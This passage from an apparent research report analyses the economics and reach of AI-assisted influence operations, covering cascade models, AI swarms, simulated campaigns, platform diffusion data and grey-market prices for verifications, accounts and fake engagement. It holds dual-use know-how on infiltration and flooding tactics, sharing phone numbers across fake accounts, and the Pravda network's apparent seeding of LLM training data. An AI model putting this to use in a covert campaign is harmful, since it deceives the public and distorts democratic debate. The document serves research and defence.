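Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the popular idea that a few unusually influential people drive changes in opinion. In their simulations, each person adopts an idea once a large enough fraction of the people who influence them has adopted it. They compared how far an idea spread when the first adopter was among the most influential 10% of people with how far it spread when the first adopter was an average person.

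In Watts and Dodds's simulations, large cascades happened only where enough people would adopt an idea after seeing a single neighbour do so, and where enough of those people influenced one another. An ordinary person could start a large cascade when this "critical mass" existed, and even an influential person set off only a small local one when it didn't. Under most conditions influentials were only modestly more important than average, though some networks gave them a disproportionate effect. Watts and Dodds had to use simulated networks because there was little evidence about who influences whom in real life.

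If these models are right, an operator can't produce a large cascade simply by hiring a celebrity or writing more posts, because large cascades depend on how easily the population is persuaded. But an operator with many cheap accounts can try more communities, and so has a better chance of finding a receptive one.

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) gave similar advice in *Everyone's an Influencer*, based on real data. They followed 74 million postings of links on Twitter in 2009, most of which nobody passed on. The largest cascades tended to start with users who had many followers and whose earlier links had spread, but predictions about any particular user or link were unreliable. They concluded that marketers should spread their money over many potential influencers and rely on the average effect.

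Whether those influencers should be large or small depends on how much it costs to find people relative to paying them. Bakshy and colleagues found that the most influential users are sometimes the most cost-effective, but that people of average or below-average influence are more cost-effective under a wide range of plausible assumptions.

Suppose an operator pays one cent per follower for a post, plus the cost of finding and recruiting each account. An account with 500 followers brings half a repost on average, and one with 500,000 brings 200. The large account's followers are less likely to repost, which favours small accounts.

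| Cost of recruiting one account | Cost per repost, 500 followers | Cost per repost, 500,000 followers |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $25.10 |
| $7.50 | $25 | $25.04 |
| $1 | $12 | $25.01 |

AI may matter more for recruiting accounts than for writing posts. A language model can search for suitable accounts and write each one a personal message, which the Agency's staff did by hand in Florida. If that work becomes nearly free, hiring many small accounts becomes cheaper than hiring a few famous ones.

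### The case for volume

The strongest argument that cheap content increases reach is that nobody can tell in advance which posts will spread widely, and the few that do get most of the attention. On the Huffington Post, one of seven advertisements drew 140,088 of the 188,669 extra views, although it had been shown to only 4,073 paid viewers. When success is this uneven and unpredictable, an operator may do best by posting as much as possible.

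The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe such uneven results. The probability that a post gets more than *x* views is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest number of views a post can get and *a* sets how quickly large results become rare. For *a* above 1, the average is *am*/(*a* − 1). If *m* is 10 and *a* is 1.5, posts average 30 views, but one in a thousand gets more than 1,000 and one in a million gets more than 100,000.

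| Posts | Expected total views | Views that about one post exceeds | Chance that some post exceeds 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 4,600 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 22,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 million | 100,000 | 63% |

Total views grow in proportion to the number of posts. Views of the most-viewed post grow more slowly, as the number of posts to the power 1/*a*, so an operator whose budget now buys 3.3 times as many posts can expect its top post to get about 2.2 times as many views. That increase may still matter a lot, because a post with 100,000 views might attract a journalist or a politician and move the operation up the Breakout Scale.

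At the previous section's prices, a million attempts cost $400,000 if people write them and about $1,600 in output charges if GPT-6.2 Astra writes them without review. The lower price makes a million attempts affordable to operators who could not pay people to write them.

### What limits volume

The argument holds only if each post is an independent draw from the same distribution and reaches a separate audience. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met.

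Audiences overlap, so the number of people reached grows more slowly than the number of views. Suppose an operation can post in only one community of 100,000 people, and each view comes from a random member. A thousand posts at 30 views each reach about 26,000 different people, and ten thousand posts reach about 95,000. A hundred thousand posts reach everybody, but the last 90,000 add only about 5,000 people, and nearly all their views come from people who have already seen a post.

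*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates how posts spread on a network like Twitter's. In its model, ten times as many reshares brought only about 6.3 times as many viewers for posts from fake accounts and 3.6 times as many for posts from real ones, because the people who reshared a popular post increasingly had the same followers.

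Truong and colleagues built on a model by Weng and colleagues (2012), who showed that when many posts compete for people's limited attention, some go viral whatever their quality. This supports the idea that luck is enough to produce a hit. Limited attention also means that posts aren't independent, because a post that gains a place in somebody's feed pushes out another, which at high volume may belong to the same operator.

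Suppose a community's feeds carry 1,000 posts a day from other people. An operator who adds 100 posts has 9% of the total, one who adds 1,000 has half, and one who adds 10,000 has 91%. Each additional post increases the operator's share by less than the one before. A bigger problem for the operator is that AI is cheap for everyone. If ordinary users, advertisers and rival operations also post ten times as much, an operator who posts ten times as much has the same share as before.

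Platforms can throttle accounts too. If a platform halves the visibility of every post from an account that doubles its output, the extra posts bring no extra views. The operator then has to add accounts to reach more people, and the cost of accounts limits the volume. One operator's accounts also tend to get caught together, because an investigator who finds one may find the rest. A million posts from one network are therefore much riskier for the operator than a million independent ones. The section on prices covers how often platforms remove accounts.

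Finally, many of an operation's posts may never reach a real person, as happened to Spamouflage Dragon's. If only one post in a hundred does, only 10,000 of a million posts have any chance to spread, and the chance that at least one gets more than 100,000 views drops from 63% to 1%. Spending on followers for the existing accounts could then be worth more than producing more content.

### When people need several sources

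Sharing a joke takes little persuasion. Going to a protest or backing an unpopular opinion is riskier, and many people will do it only after several others have. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called this complex contagion, as opposed to simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough.

Under simple contagion, a second persona repeating a message adds less than the first. Under complex contagion it may add much more, because people need to hear the message from more than one source before they adopt it.

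| Personas | Chance of seeing at least one | Chance of seeing at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% |

Going from five personas to ten makes someone a third more likely to be convinced if they need only one source, and more than five times as likely if they need three.

This could raise *R* itself. Suppose each person in a community has 20 contacts, and believes and shares a message only after getting it from three sources. A single real sharer convinces nobody, so *R* is 0. If personas already supply two sources to one person in 25, the sharer's post is the third source for 0.8 contacts on average, so *R* is 0.8 and the message ends up with five times as many believers as it started with. If the personas reach one person in 20, *R* is 1.

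The best argument that AI changes more than the cost of production is that people may count AI-written personas as separate sources. Readers may treat copied posts as one source however many accounts post them, but language models can give each persona its own history, opinions and wording.

The argument holds only if the personas already appear in people's feeds and people believe the personas are independent. It also isn't clear that political posts spread by complex contagion. Truong and colleagues used simple contagion, citing theoretical and empirical support, and conceded only that some kinds of harmful information may need several sources to spread.

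Planning such a campaign would also be harder. Kempe and colleagues' guarantee relies on thresholds that are random and unknown. If everybody has the same fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts, returns may not diminish, because seeds do nothing until enough of them are in the same place. In that case no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An operator could therefore spend heavily on personas and end up just below the threshold in every part of the network.

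### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could do all of this at once. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They write that one operator could run thousands of such personas.

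In their view, the main danger is what they call synthetic consensus, in which agents plant the same idea in many separate communities and like each other's posts so that the idea seems widely held. People who are influenced by their peers then adjust their own opinions and may pass the idea on. In the terms used above, the swarm supplies the missing sources and raises *R*. Because agents can stay in a community for months, they could also build the followers and ties that a new persona lacks.

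Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Agency's work on Twitter in 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinion or turnout. They think human staff were too slow and too expensive to keep adjusting their messages. Their account of how swarms would harm democracy is largely a forecast, and they call the harms conditional. They expect the most damage where platforms reward coordinated messages and put engagement ahead of authenticity, and less if people move to smaller groups or rely more on verified news outlets.

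They suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments, testing different versions of a message and spreading the winners. If the best version had a much higher *R*, this would be worth more than any saving on writing. But a standard statistical test needs about 3,800 viewers for each version to distinguish a 3% share rate from a 2% one. Testing a thousand versions would take 3.8 million viewers, far more than most operations ever reach. Methods that drop weak versions early need fewer viewers, but a swarm with a small audience will still be slow to find the best version, however quickly it writes.

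Volume may be more useful when the target is software rather than people. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the network is aimed at the software that gathers training data for language models. Its articles can enter that data without human readers, so limits on human attention don't apply at that stage. If the models picked up its claims, people would encounter them later in chatbot answers.

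Schroeder and colleagues also describe how a flood of AI posts could work against small operators. Users and ranking algorithms may start to rely on signs of trust such as follower counts, official verification and existing fame. Attention would move towards celebrities, politicians and major brands. An operator would find it harder to reach people through new accounts and have more reason to buy or win over established ones.

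### Simulated campaigns

Truong and colleagues compared several of these tactics directly. They built a simulated platform from a real Twitter network of 10,006 accounts, each following about 180 others, and added about 500 fake accounts. Each feed holds only its 15 most recent posts. At each step an account writes a new post or reshares one from its feed, and it is more likely to choose posts that are appealing, recent and already popular with the accounts it follows. The fake accounts post only content with a quality score of zero.

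The researchers varied three tactics. Infiltration is the chance that any given real account follows any given fake one. Flooding is the number of times a fake account shares the same message to make it look more popular. Deception is the chance that a fake account's post is as appealing as possible. They measured the average quality of the posts in real people's feeds, as a percentage of what it would be without the fake accounts.

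| Tactics | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | below 50% |
| Flooding 64 times over, with infiltration of 1% | below 70% |
| Maximum deception, with infiltration of 1% | about 70% |
| Infiltration of 10%, with either maximum flooding or maximum deception | 40% |
| All three at maximum | 30% |

Cheap content makes flooding easier, and perhaps deception, while infiltration means getting real people to follow the accounts. Infiltration did the most damage. With infiltration at 1%, flooding and deception together did little more damage than either alone. Fake posts score zero for quality, so a quality below 50% means they filled roughly half of the feeds or more.

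However, 10% infiltration is an extreme case. With 500 fake accounts, it means the average person follows 50 of them, more than a fifth of all the accounts that person follows. Few real operations could achieve that. At 1%, the average person follows five, and flooding or deception then cuts quality by about 30%. A modest following may therefore be enough for volume to matter.

The fake accounts also did more harm when they won followers at random than when they targeted accounts with many followers. Posts aimed at popular accounts crowded each other out and didn't reach most of the network. This is consistent with Watts and Dodds's argument that an operator doesn't need to depend on influential people, at least if the aim is to spread content as widely as possible. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), whose author worked on a similar simulation, applies the finding to AI.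 Once agents have infiltrated a group, they can make it look as though most people agree with them.

The simulation leaves out several things that would affect a real campaign. Accounts never unfollow each other, and the platform never recommends posts from strangers, although many real feeds now do. Users don't have beliefs either, so the results describe only what people see.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added beliefs to the model. A language model played 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 operators on a simulated platform. The operators ran a campaign through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and another AI agent managed them. The researchers paired each run with one that had the same civilians but no operators, and repeated each comparison 13 times.

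Their measure, directional lift, is how much further the average civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, moves towards the campaign's goal with operators present than without them. If trust in an institution fell by 0.4 with a campaign against it and by 0.1 without one, the lift would be 0.3.

| Campaign goal | Directional lift |
|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 |
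| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 |

All three results were statistically significant but small for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account, but they passed on little of the material. Most of the spread therefore came from the operators' own activity rather than cascades.

The size of the lift depends on a rule the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. The civilian's opinion then moves by that rating, multiplied by trust in the source, a discount for repetition, the model's confidence in its rating, a weight for that person and a fixed update rate. Doubling the update rate would make each post move opinion twice as far, except near the ends of the scale. Olejnik and colleagues say the results don't estimate persuasion in the real world.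 The statistical test shows only that the lift would appear again in more runs of the same simulation.

Simulated populations can't show how willing real people are to share a message, how many sources they need or how far a post changes their minds, because the researchers, or the language model they chose, set those values. A larger simulation doesn't solve the problem. Olejnik and colleagues also ran one with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but it tested whether their software could handle that many agents.

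## How far posts travel on real platforms

Platform records show how often real people share the posts they see, while the previous section's simulations relied on assumed rates. The largest measurements date from around 2011, when Twitter showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok now fill much of their feeds with posts from accounts their users don't follow, which changes how much an operator gains from an extra post.

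### Cascades among followers

Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how seven products and kinds of content spread online. They counted an "adoption" when somebody took a deliberate step, such as posting a link or buying phone credit, but not when somebody only saw a link. A person who adopted with no earlier adopter among their contacts was a seed. In three of the seven cases, the researchers could see directly who had recruited whom. In the other four, they credited each adoption to whichever of the person's contacts had adopted first, which counts some coincidences as sharing and so overstates the spread.

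| What spread | Adopters | Seeds who recruited nobody | Average cascade, with the seed | Adoptions within one step of a seed | Implied *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos on Twitter | 1.3 million | 96% | 1.1 | 96% | 0.09 |
| News stories on Twitter | 288,000 | 95% | 1.2 | 98% | 0.17 |
| An online puzzle game | 2,900 | 94% | 1.2 | 97% | 0.17 |
| Yahoo's paid phone calls | 1.8 million | 92% | 1.2 | 94% | 0.17 |
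| Yahoo's "kindness" campaign | 59,000 | 89% | 1.2 | 99% | 0.17 |
| A Facebook quiz about friends' politics | 2,500 | 84% | 1.4 | 94% | 0.29 |
| A tool for watching videos together | 374,000 | 73% | 1.4 | 96% | 0.29 |

The last column is calculated from the previous section's formula for the average cascade, 1/(1 − *R*). All seven values of *R* are below one third. In that range, doubling the number of seeds adds more reach than doubling *R*, so an operator on these platforms would have gained more from finding new seeds than from making posts more shareable.

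Even if most cascades are small, a few large ones could account for most adoptions. Similarly, most jumps of bird flu to humans have infected one person or a few, yet most people who ever caught it probably did so in the 1918 pandemic. Goel, Watts and Goldstein looked for such a pattern and did not find one. Cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10% of adoptions in every case. The four largest were all on Twitter, and in two of them almost everyone got the link directly from one user with a very large following.

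A few million adoptions might still be too few to catch an event that happens once in a million posts, so Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) collected about a billion cascades for *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. These covered every tweet between July 2011 and June 2012 that linked to one of several popular sites for news, videos, images or petitions. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the original. About one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. These rates fit a Pareto distribution with *a* of about 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the previous section's example.

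If an operator's posts had spread as well as the average link, ten thousand of them would have produced two or three cascades of 100 posts, and a million about ten cascades of 1,000. But the average link came from a user who already had followers, and about 99% of all posts came from the person who introduced the link or that person's immediate followers. A million posts from accounts that nobody followed would hardly have spread.

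The researchers also examined how the rare large cascades grew, using a measure called structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. It is just under 2 if 99 people repost directly from one account, and about 34 if 100 people form a chain in which each reposts from the one before. For images and videos, the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more, so most of these grew through one or a few big broadcasts. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated for images, videos and petitions, and only weakly related for news. Goel, Anderson and colleagues concluded that popularity depended largely on the size of the largest single broadcast.

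Petitions differed, with a median between 7 and 8 at every size, equivalent to a tree that branches for three or four generations. The researchers suspect that petitions have few big accounts to broadcast them, whereas celebrities post pictures to tens of millions of followers. A covert political campaign without famous supporters is in much the same position, so its messages may also have to spread further from person to person.

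These studies count the people who posted something, not the people who saw it, so a tweet that a million followers read and none reposted is a cascade of one. The figures do show that sharing added little to the original audience. If the people who reposted had as many followers as the people they copied, 0.3 extra posts per original post would have added at most about 30% to the number of viewers.

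### Feeds that recommend strangers' posts

Recommendation feeds make a post's reach depend less on its author's follower count. Software estimates how likely each user is to watch, like or comment on a post and fills the feed with posts that score well, including posts by people the user has never heard of. TikTok's main feed, For You, works this way. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), it accounts for most views on the platform, and a post's reach there is only weakly related to how many followers its author has.

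Facebook moved in the same direction to compete. Its owner, Meta, publishes the share of US Feed views that go to "unconnected" posts, which come from outside a user's friends, groups and followed Pages. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) compiled the earlier figures in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, and the later ones come from Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024, 2026).

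| Quarter | Unconnected posts' share of Feed views |
|---|---|
| April to June 2021 | 8% |
| July to September 2023 | 24% |
| April to June 2024 | 29.6% |
| January to March 2026 | 39.0% |
| April to June 2026 | 36.6% |

Posts from family and friends made up 57% of what people saw on Facebook, according to the company's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). By the second quarter of 2026, posts from friends had fallen to 20.2% of views, although Meta changed its categories in between, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

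The Feed figures leave out advertisements and anything watched elsewhere in the app, but evidence from the American government's antitrust case against Meta covers the whole app. In January 2025, content from friends made up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, according to Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. The judge found that TikTok and YouTube depend even more on recommended content.

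For an influence operation, this removes part of the obstacle that the Twitter studies describe. The platform now supplies some seeds for free and chooses them separately for each post. An extra post from a new account can reach people whom the previous post missed, so the argument for posting in volume is stronger on TikTok in 2026 than it was on Twitter in 2012.

Recommendation feeds also replace videos quickly. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that almost 45% of the Reels (short videos) Instagram recommended in the third quarter of 2026 were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the previous quarter. To stay in such a feed, an account has to keep publishing, which AI makes much cheaper.

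An operator's posts still have to compete with every other post for a place in the feed, and Meta can demote Pages and websites it distrusts. Views are also spread across many posts. In the second quarter of 2026, the 20 most widely seen posts received about 0.03% of all Feed views in the United States, though the top one reached 38.9 million accounts. Meta notes that different people seldom see the same content. An operator could have many small successes under these conditions, but one who needs a whole electorate to hear a single claim would have to get it into people's feeds many times.

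Facebook's recommendations have not helped operations that rely on articles. Posts linking to outside websites drew just under 13% of Feed views in 2021 and 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Links in unconnected posts, which come from accounts the user doesn't follow, drew only 0.2%. A fake news site such as DC Weekly, which more than doubled its output with AI, is likely to get very few readers from Facebook unless somebody turns its stories into pictures, videos or plain posts.

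### How AI-made posts perform

Spammers quickly tried AI content on the new feeds. DiResta and Goldstein examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Popular subjects included log cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus. In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers. One image of a kitchen got 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, and was among the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters did not realise that the images were artificial, and some congratulated AI-generated children on their paintings.

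The owners of these Pages seem to have wanted money or popularity and had no political message. Many sent people to websites full of advertisements, and some sold products that did not exist. Their success shows that an operator can now attract a large audience with almost free pictures, if the audience does not have to agree with anything.

It is less clear how much of that audience came from the images. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject, and some had been stolen. A touring rock band's Page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" at the end of December 2023 and gained 328,900 followers within about a week. DiResta and Goldstein treat jumps like this as suspicious because Page owners can add fake followers. The study's sample includes only Pages that were already posting AI images in bulk, so it can't show how many people tried the same thing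 and gave up.

Two studies of X, formerly Twitter, compare AI-made falsehoods with other kinds. Both use Community Notes, a system in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 posts that had received a note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify from the notes which posts contained AI-made material, and found 6,024, or 7.3%.

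On average, the AI-made misleading posts got 40% more views and 17% more reposts than the other misleading posts. Some of that difference comes from the posts' topics, whether they had a picture or video, and who posted them. After controlling for such factors, the researchers estimate that AI-made posts got 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

The accounts behind the AI posts were smaller than the others but still averaged 596,041 followers, compared with 881,884. Posts in the sample averaged about two million views each. Volunteers write notes on posts they come across, and a note needs enough ratings from different kinds of people before it counts as helpful, so obscure posts rarely get into the data. The study therefore compares AI and non-AI posts that already had an audience, and it doesn't show whether AI helps an unknown account get one.

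The AI-made posts were also more likely to be entertainment (about 19%, nearly twice the share among the other posts). The model that labelled the posts rated 77% of the AI-made ones as hardly believable, compared with 62% of the others. An operator who needs people to believe a post gains little when they share it because it is funny.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the record to January 2026 and included notes that never received a helpful rating. They sorted more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts by type of deception, then divided each type's share of the most engaging 1% of posts by its share of all posts. A value above 1 means that the type is overrepresented among the most engaging posts.

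| Kind of deception | Share of image posts | Presence among image hits | Share of video posts | Presence among video hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real media, misleading caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited media | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated media | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

AI-generated media get more attention than their share of posts would predict, and their number has risen with each release of a popular image or video generator. But people who want to mislead still mostly put false captions on real pictures, which was already free before generative AI. AI media also drew relatively more likes and fewer reposts and replies than real media with false captions, which suggests that they rank well without setting off longer chains of reposts.

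Together, the two studies of X suggest a modest advantage for each post, perhaps a tenth to a fifth more engagement. This is small compared with the 70% saving on production, and neither study could separate the effect of AI from the novelty of the images or the habits of the people who post them.

### Iranian narratives on Bluesky

Foreign-backed political campaigns are harder to measure because researchers have to guess which accounts belong to them. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, examined 19 accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. The researchers picked accounts that behaved like those in earlier reports on Iranian operations, but they do not claim that Iran ran any of them. They collected 9,012 posts from the accounts' feeds between 28 February and 31 March 2026.

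Posts that played on divisions among Americans and their allies did best, averaging 150 reposts and 470 likes. Posts about Iranian strength and suffering averaged 45 reposts, although nearly 40% of them carried a video, a larger share than in the other groups. AI-made footage of successful Iranian strikes belongs to this less popular theme. Posts with video did better overall, but CSIS did not measure how many of the videos were AI-made.

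The 19 accounts were active in 15 communities, but they formed almost no bridges between communities, and what they posted in one did not carry over to another. Eleven of the communities depended heavily on a single account. Reposts were also uneven, with the two busiest accounts receiving more than 5,000 each and the fifth busiest about 1,900.

These averages overstate how well such accounts do. About 42% of the posts were the 19 accounts' reposts of other people's, so a popular politician's post would count towards the average. The researchers also found the accounts through Bluesky's Discover feed, which recommends posts, so the accounts were already getting some exposure. CSIS estimates that 293,666 users saw the divisive posts, which made up 23% of the total, or about 2,070 posts. At 470 likes each, those posts would have collected about 970,000 likes, more than three for every person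 who saw them, so either the estimate is too low or a small and loyal group liked many of the posts.

### More supply, the same attention

Music is the clearest case of AI output growing much faster than its audience. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. AI tracks account for 1 to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning software, not listeners, played the tracks. If that proportion still held, real people playing AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

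Uploading a song, like posting a message in an influence operation, doesn't guarantee an audience, even for someone who uploads a thousand songs. But songs and posts differ in several other ways, and most of these differences make the gap between uploads and plays look wider than the equivalent gap would be in a social media feed.

Deezer compares today's uploads with all of today's streams, including those of songs that are decades old, so new songs by human musicians also get a small share. If tracks less than a year old drew 10% of streams and AI tracks drew 2 of those 10 percentage points, AI would have a fifth of the listening to new music, against half of the supply. Feeds are much less biased towards old material, as the figures for Instagram show. People also play a favourite song hundreds of times, while few look at the same post twice.

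AI tracks' low share of streams is partly Deezer's own doing, because it labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. Recommendations are how the kitchen picture reached 40 million views. Fraud also matters, because uploaders who collect royalties on fake plays don't need listeners, and their tracks raise the supply figure without competing for attention. An influence operation that pads its numbers to please its funder would produce a similar pattern.

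Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in their essay *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and falsehood are overblown. They say false stories were already plentiful and easy to make, yet most people saw few of them. People who consume a lot of them do so because the stories suit their politics or their distrust of institutions, and they already had plenty to read. If this is right, extra supply won't attract extra readers. The dominance of real pictures with misleading captions on X fits the argument, because deceivers already had a free method and have mostly kept to it. So does the Bluesky study, where the most popular posts attacked a war that 61% of Americans already opposed.

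The argument is weaker for feeds that choose what users see. After their first searches, DiResta and Goldstein saw more and more AI images in their own Facebook feeds, although they followed none of the Pages that posted them. Two colleagues reported seeing such images before they had begun to look into the subject. Demand still matters here, because the software selects posts based on what people have clicked on before, but this is demand for something to look at, whereas Simon and his co-authors describe people who seek out falsehoods. A recommended post can reach somebody who would never have searched for it, if it is entertaining enough. The section on changing minds discusses whether such a person then takes any notice of a political message.

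*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the opposing case, based on supply. Besides the mass testing of messages that the argument about AI swarms predicts, cheap generation lets an operator write separately for small groups, whose members may never see a rebuttal meant for everyone else. It also lets an operator flood a channel until moderators and journalists no longer have time to check the content, which can happen even if nobody wants or believes the material. The paper supports its case with incidents chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, such as a faked video meeting that led an employee in Hong Kong to transfer large sums, but these can't show how common the harm is.

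The Community Notes data give a rough indication of whether volunteer fact-checkers can keep up with the volume of posts. AI-made videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. Because the feed favours posts less than a day old, a post can spend much of its active life without a note. Once a video had a note, however, volunteers agreed more readily if it was AI-made. A note reached consensus on 36% of the AI-made videos, against about 30% of the rest. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws make AI videos easier to settle. The same data show that detection software gets worse at telling real images from artificial ones as generators improve, so volunteers may also come to find AI videos harder to judge.

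## The prices of accounts, engagement and paid reach

An operator whose posts nobody shares or recommends has to pay for an audience. It can buy fake accounts, fake engagement, advertisements, or the help of people who already have followers. Vendors publish some of their prices, and court files and leaked documents show what a few operators spent.

### Verifying an account

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text it a code. Grey-market vendors with large stocks of phone numbers receive these codes for customers and charge a small fee for each "verification". The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks those fees. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarises a year of its data, up to July 2025. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, presents the researchers' analysis.

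According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose a few that publish both their prices and their stock. Software collects these figures daily for 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories. In the table, each country's price is an average over all platforms, and each platform's price is an average over all countries.

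| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook | $0.08 |

Japanese and Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Prices also depend on the combination of country and platform. An American number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

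The researchers also compared prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Users of the two messaging apps can see each other's phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered in one country can pass unnoticed in another. The rise suggests that somebody buys accounts for elections, but the index does not identify the buyers. The added expense is small, since a 15% increase on $1.02 adds about $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 accounts.

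The index records vendors' asking prices, and a working account can cost more. Its average is weighted by the number of verifications in stock, not the number sold. If a vendor lists 900 verifications at 5 cents and 100 at $1, the average is 14.5 cents, even if customers buy only the $1 ones because the cheap ones fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per success with the first vendor and about 29 cents with the second.

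Accounts cost the buyer less when one phone number can verify several of them. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) models this saving. Suppose a number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has other costs, *c*, that it can't share. With a separate number for each, *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*). With shared numbers, they cost *K* × *g*/*m* + *gc*, with *g*/*m* rounded up to a whole number. If *K* is 50 cents, *c* is 5 cents and *m* is 5, a hundred accounts cost $15 instead of $55.

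Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one number per account overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Operators commonly use one number for several accounts. In an earlier study, 58% of abusive Google accounts used a phone number shared by at least five accounts. Sharing is risky for operators because the common number links the accounts.

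These corrections don't make verification a large expense. Verifying the 2,740 accounts needed to publish ten million posts in a year costs $274 at ten cents each. If only one attempt in five works and the operator needs ten times as many accounts, the total is about $13,700, which is still less than the $16,000 it would cost to generate the posts with GPT-6.2 Astra without review.

### Accounts with a history

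Sellers charge far more for accounts with followers than for newly verified accounts, which have none. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 offers for X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, more than a thousand times the average price of a verification on X or Instagram.

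At that price, 2,740 accounts would cost about $430,000. This is 27 times the price of having GPT-6.2 Astra write ten million unreviewed posts, and about a third of the $1.2 million that AI drafting with human review cost in 2023. For an operator who wants its posts to start with an audience, distribution therefore costs the same order of magnitude as production, or much more if no one reviews the posts.

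Asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) examined 25,404 listings on one marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. These averages may not be directly comparable, because cheaper accounts may sell more often and many sales happen privately. But 16 sellers asked for more than $1 million, and there is little evidence that anyone pays that much.

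In the same study, the marketplace listed 4,641 YouTube channels with a combined 823 million subscribers for $160.4 million, or about $195 per thousand subscribers. Earlier researchers had found artificial subscribers on sale for $16.52 per thousand. Sellers ask about twelve times as much for an existing audience as for a fake one of the same size, though inflated listings account for some of the difference. Buyers also can't be sure of keeping the audience, since people who subscribed to a cookery channel may not stay for politics.

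### Fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has been buying likes, comments, views and followers since 2019 to see whether platforms remove them. In its first experiment, it bought 54,380 of them for €300, or about €5.50 per thousand. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) reports that the 2024 round bought 24,258 for €58, or about €2.40 per thousand. The fall in price is only approximate because the mix of purchases changed between the rounds, and comments cost much more than views.

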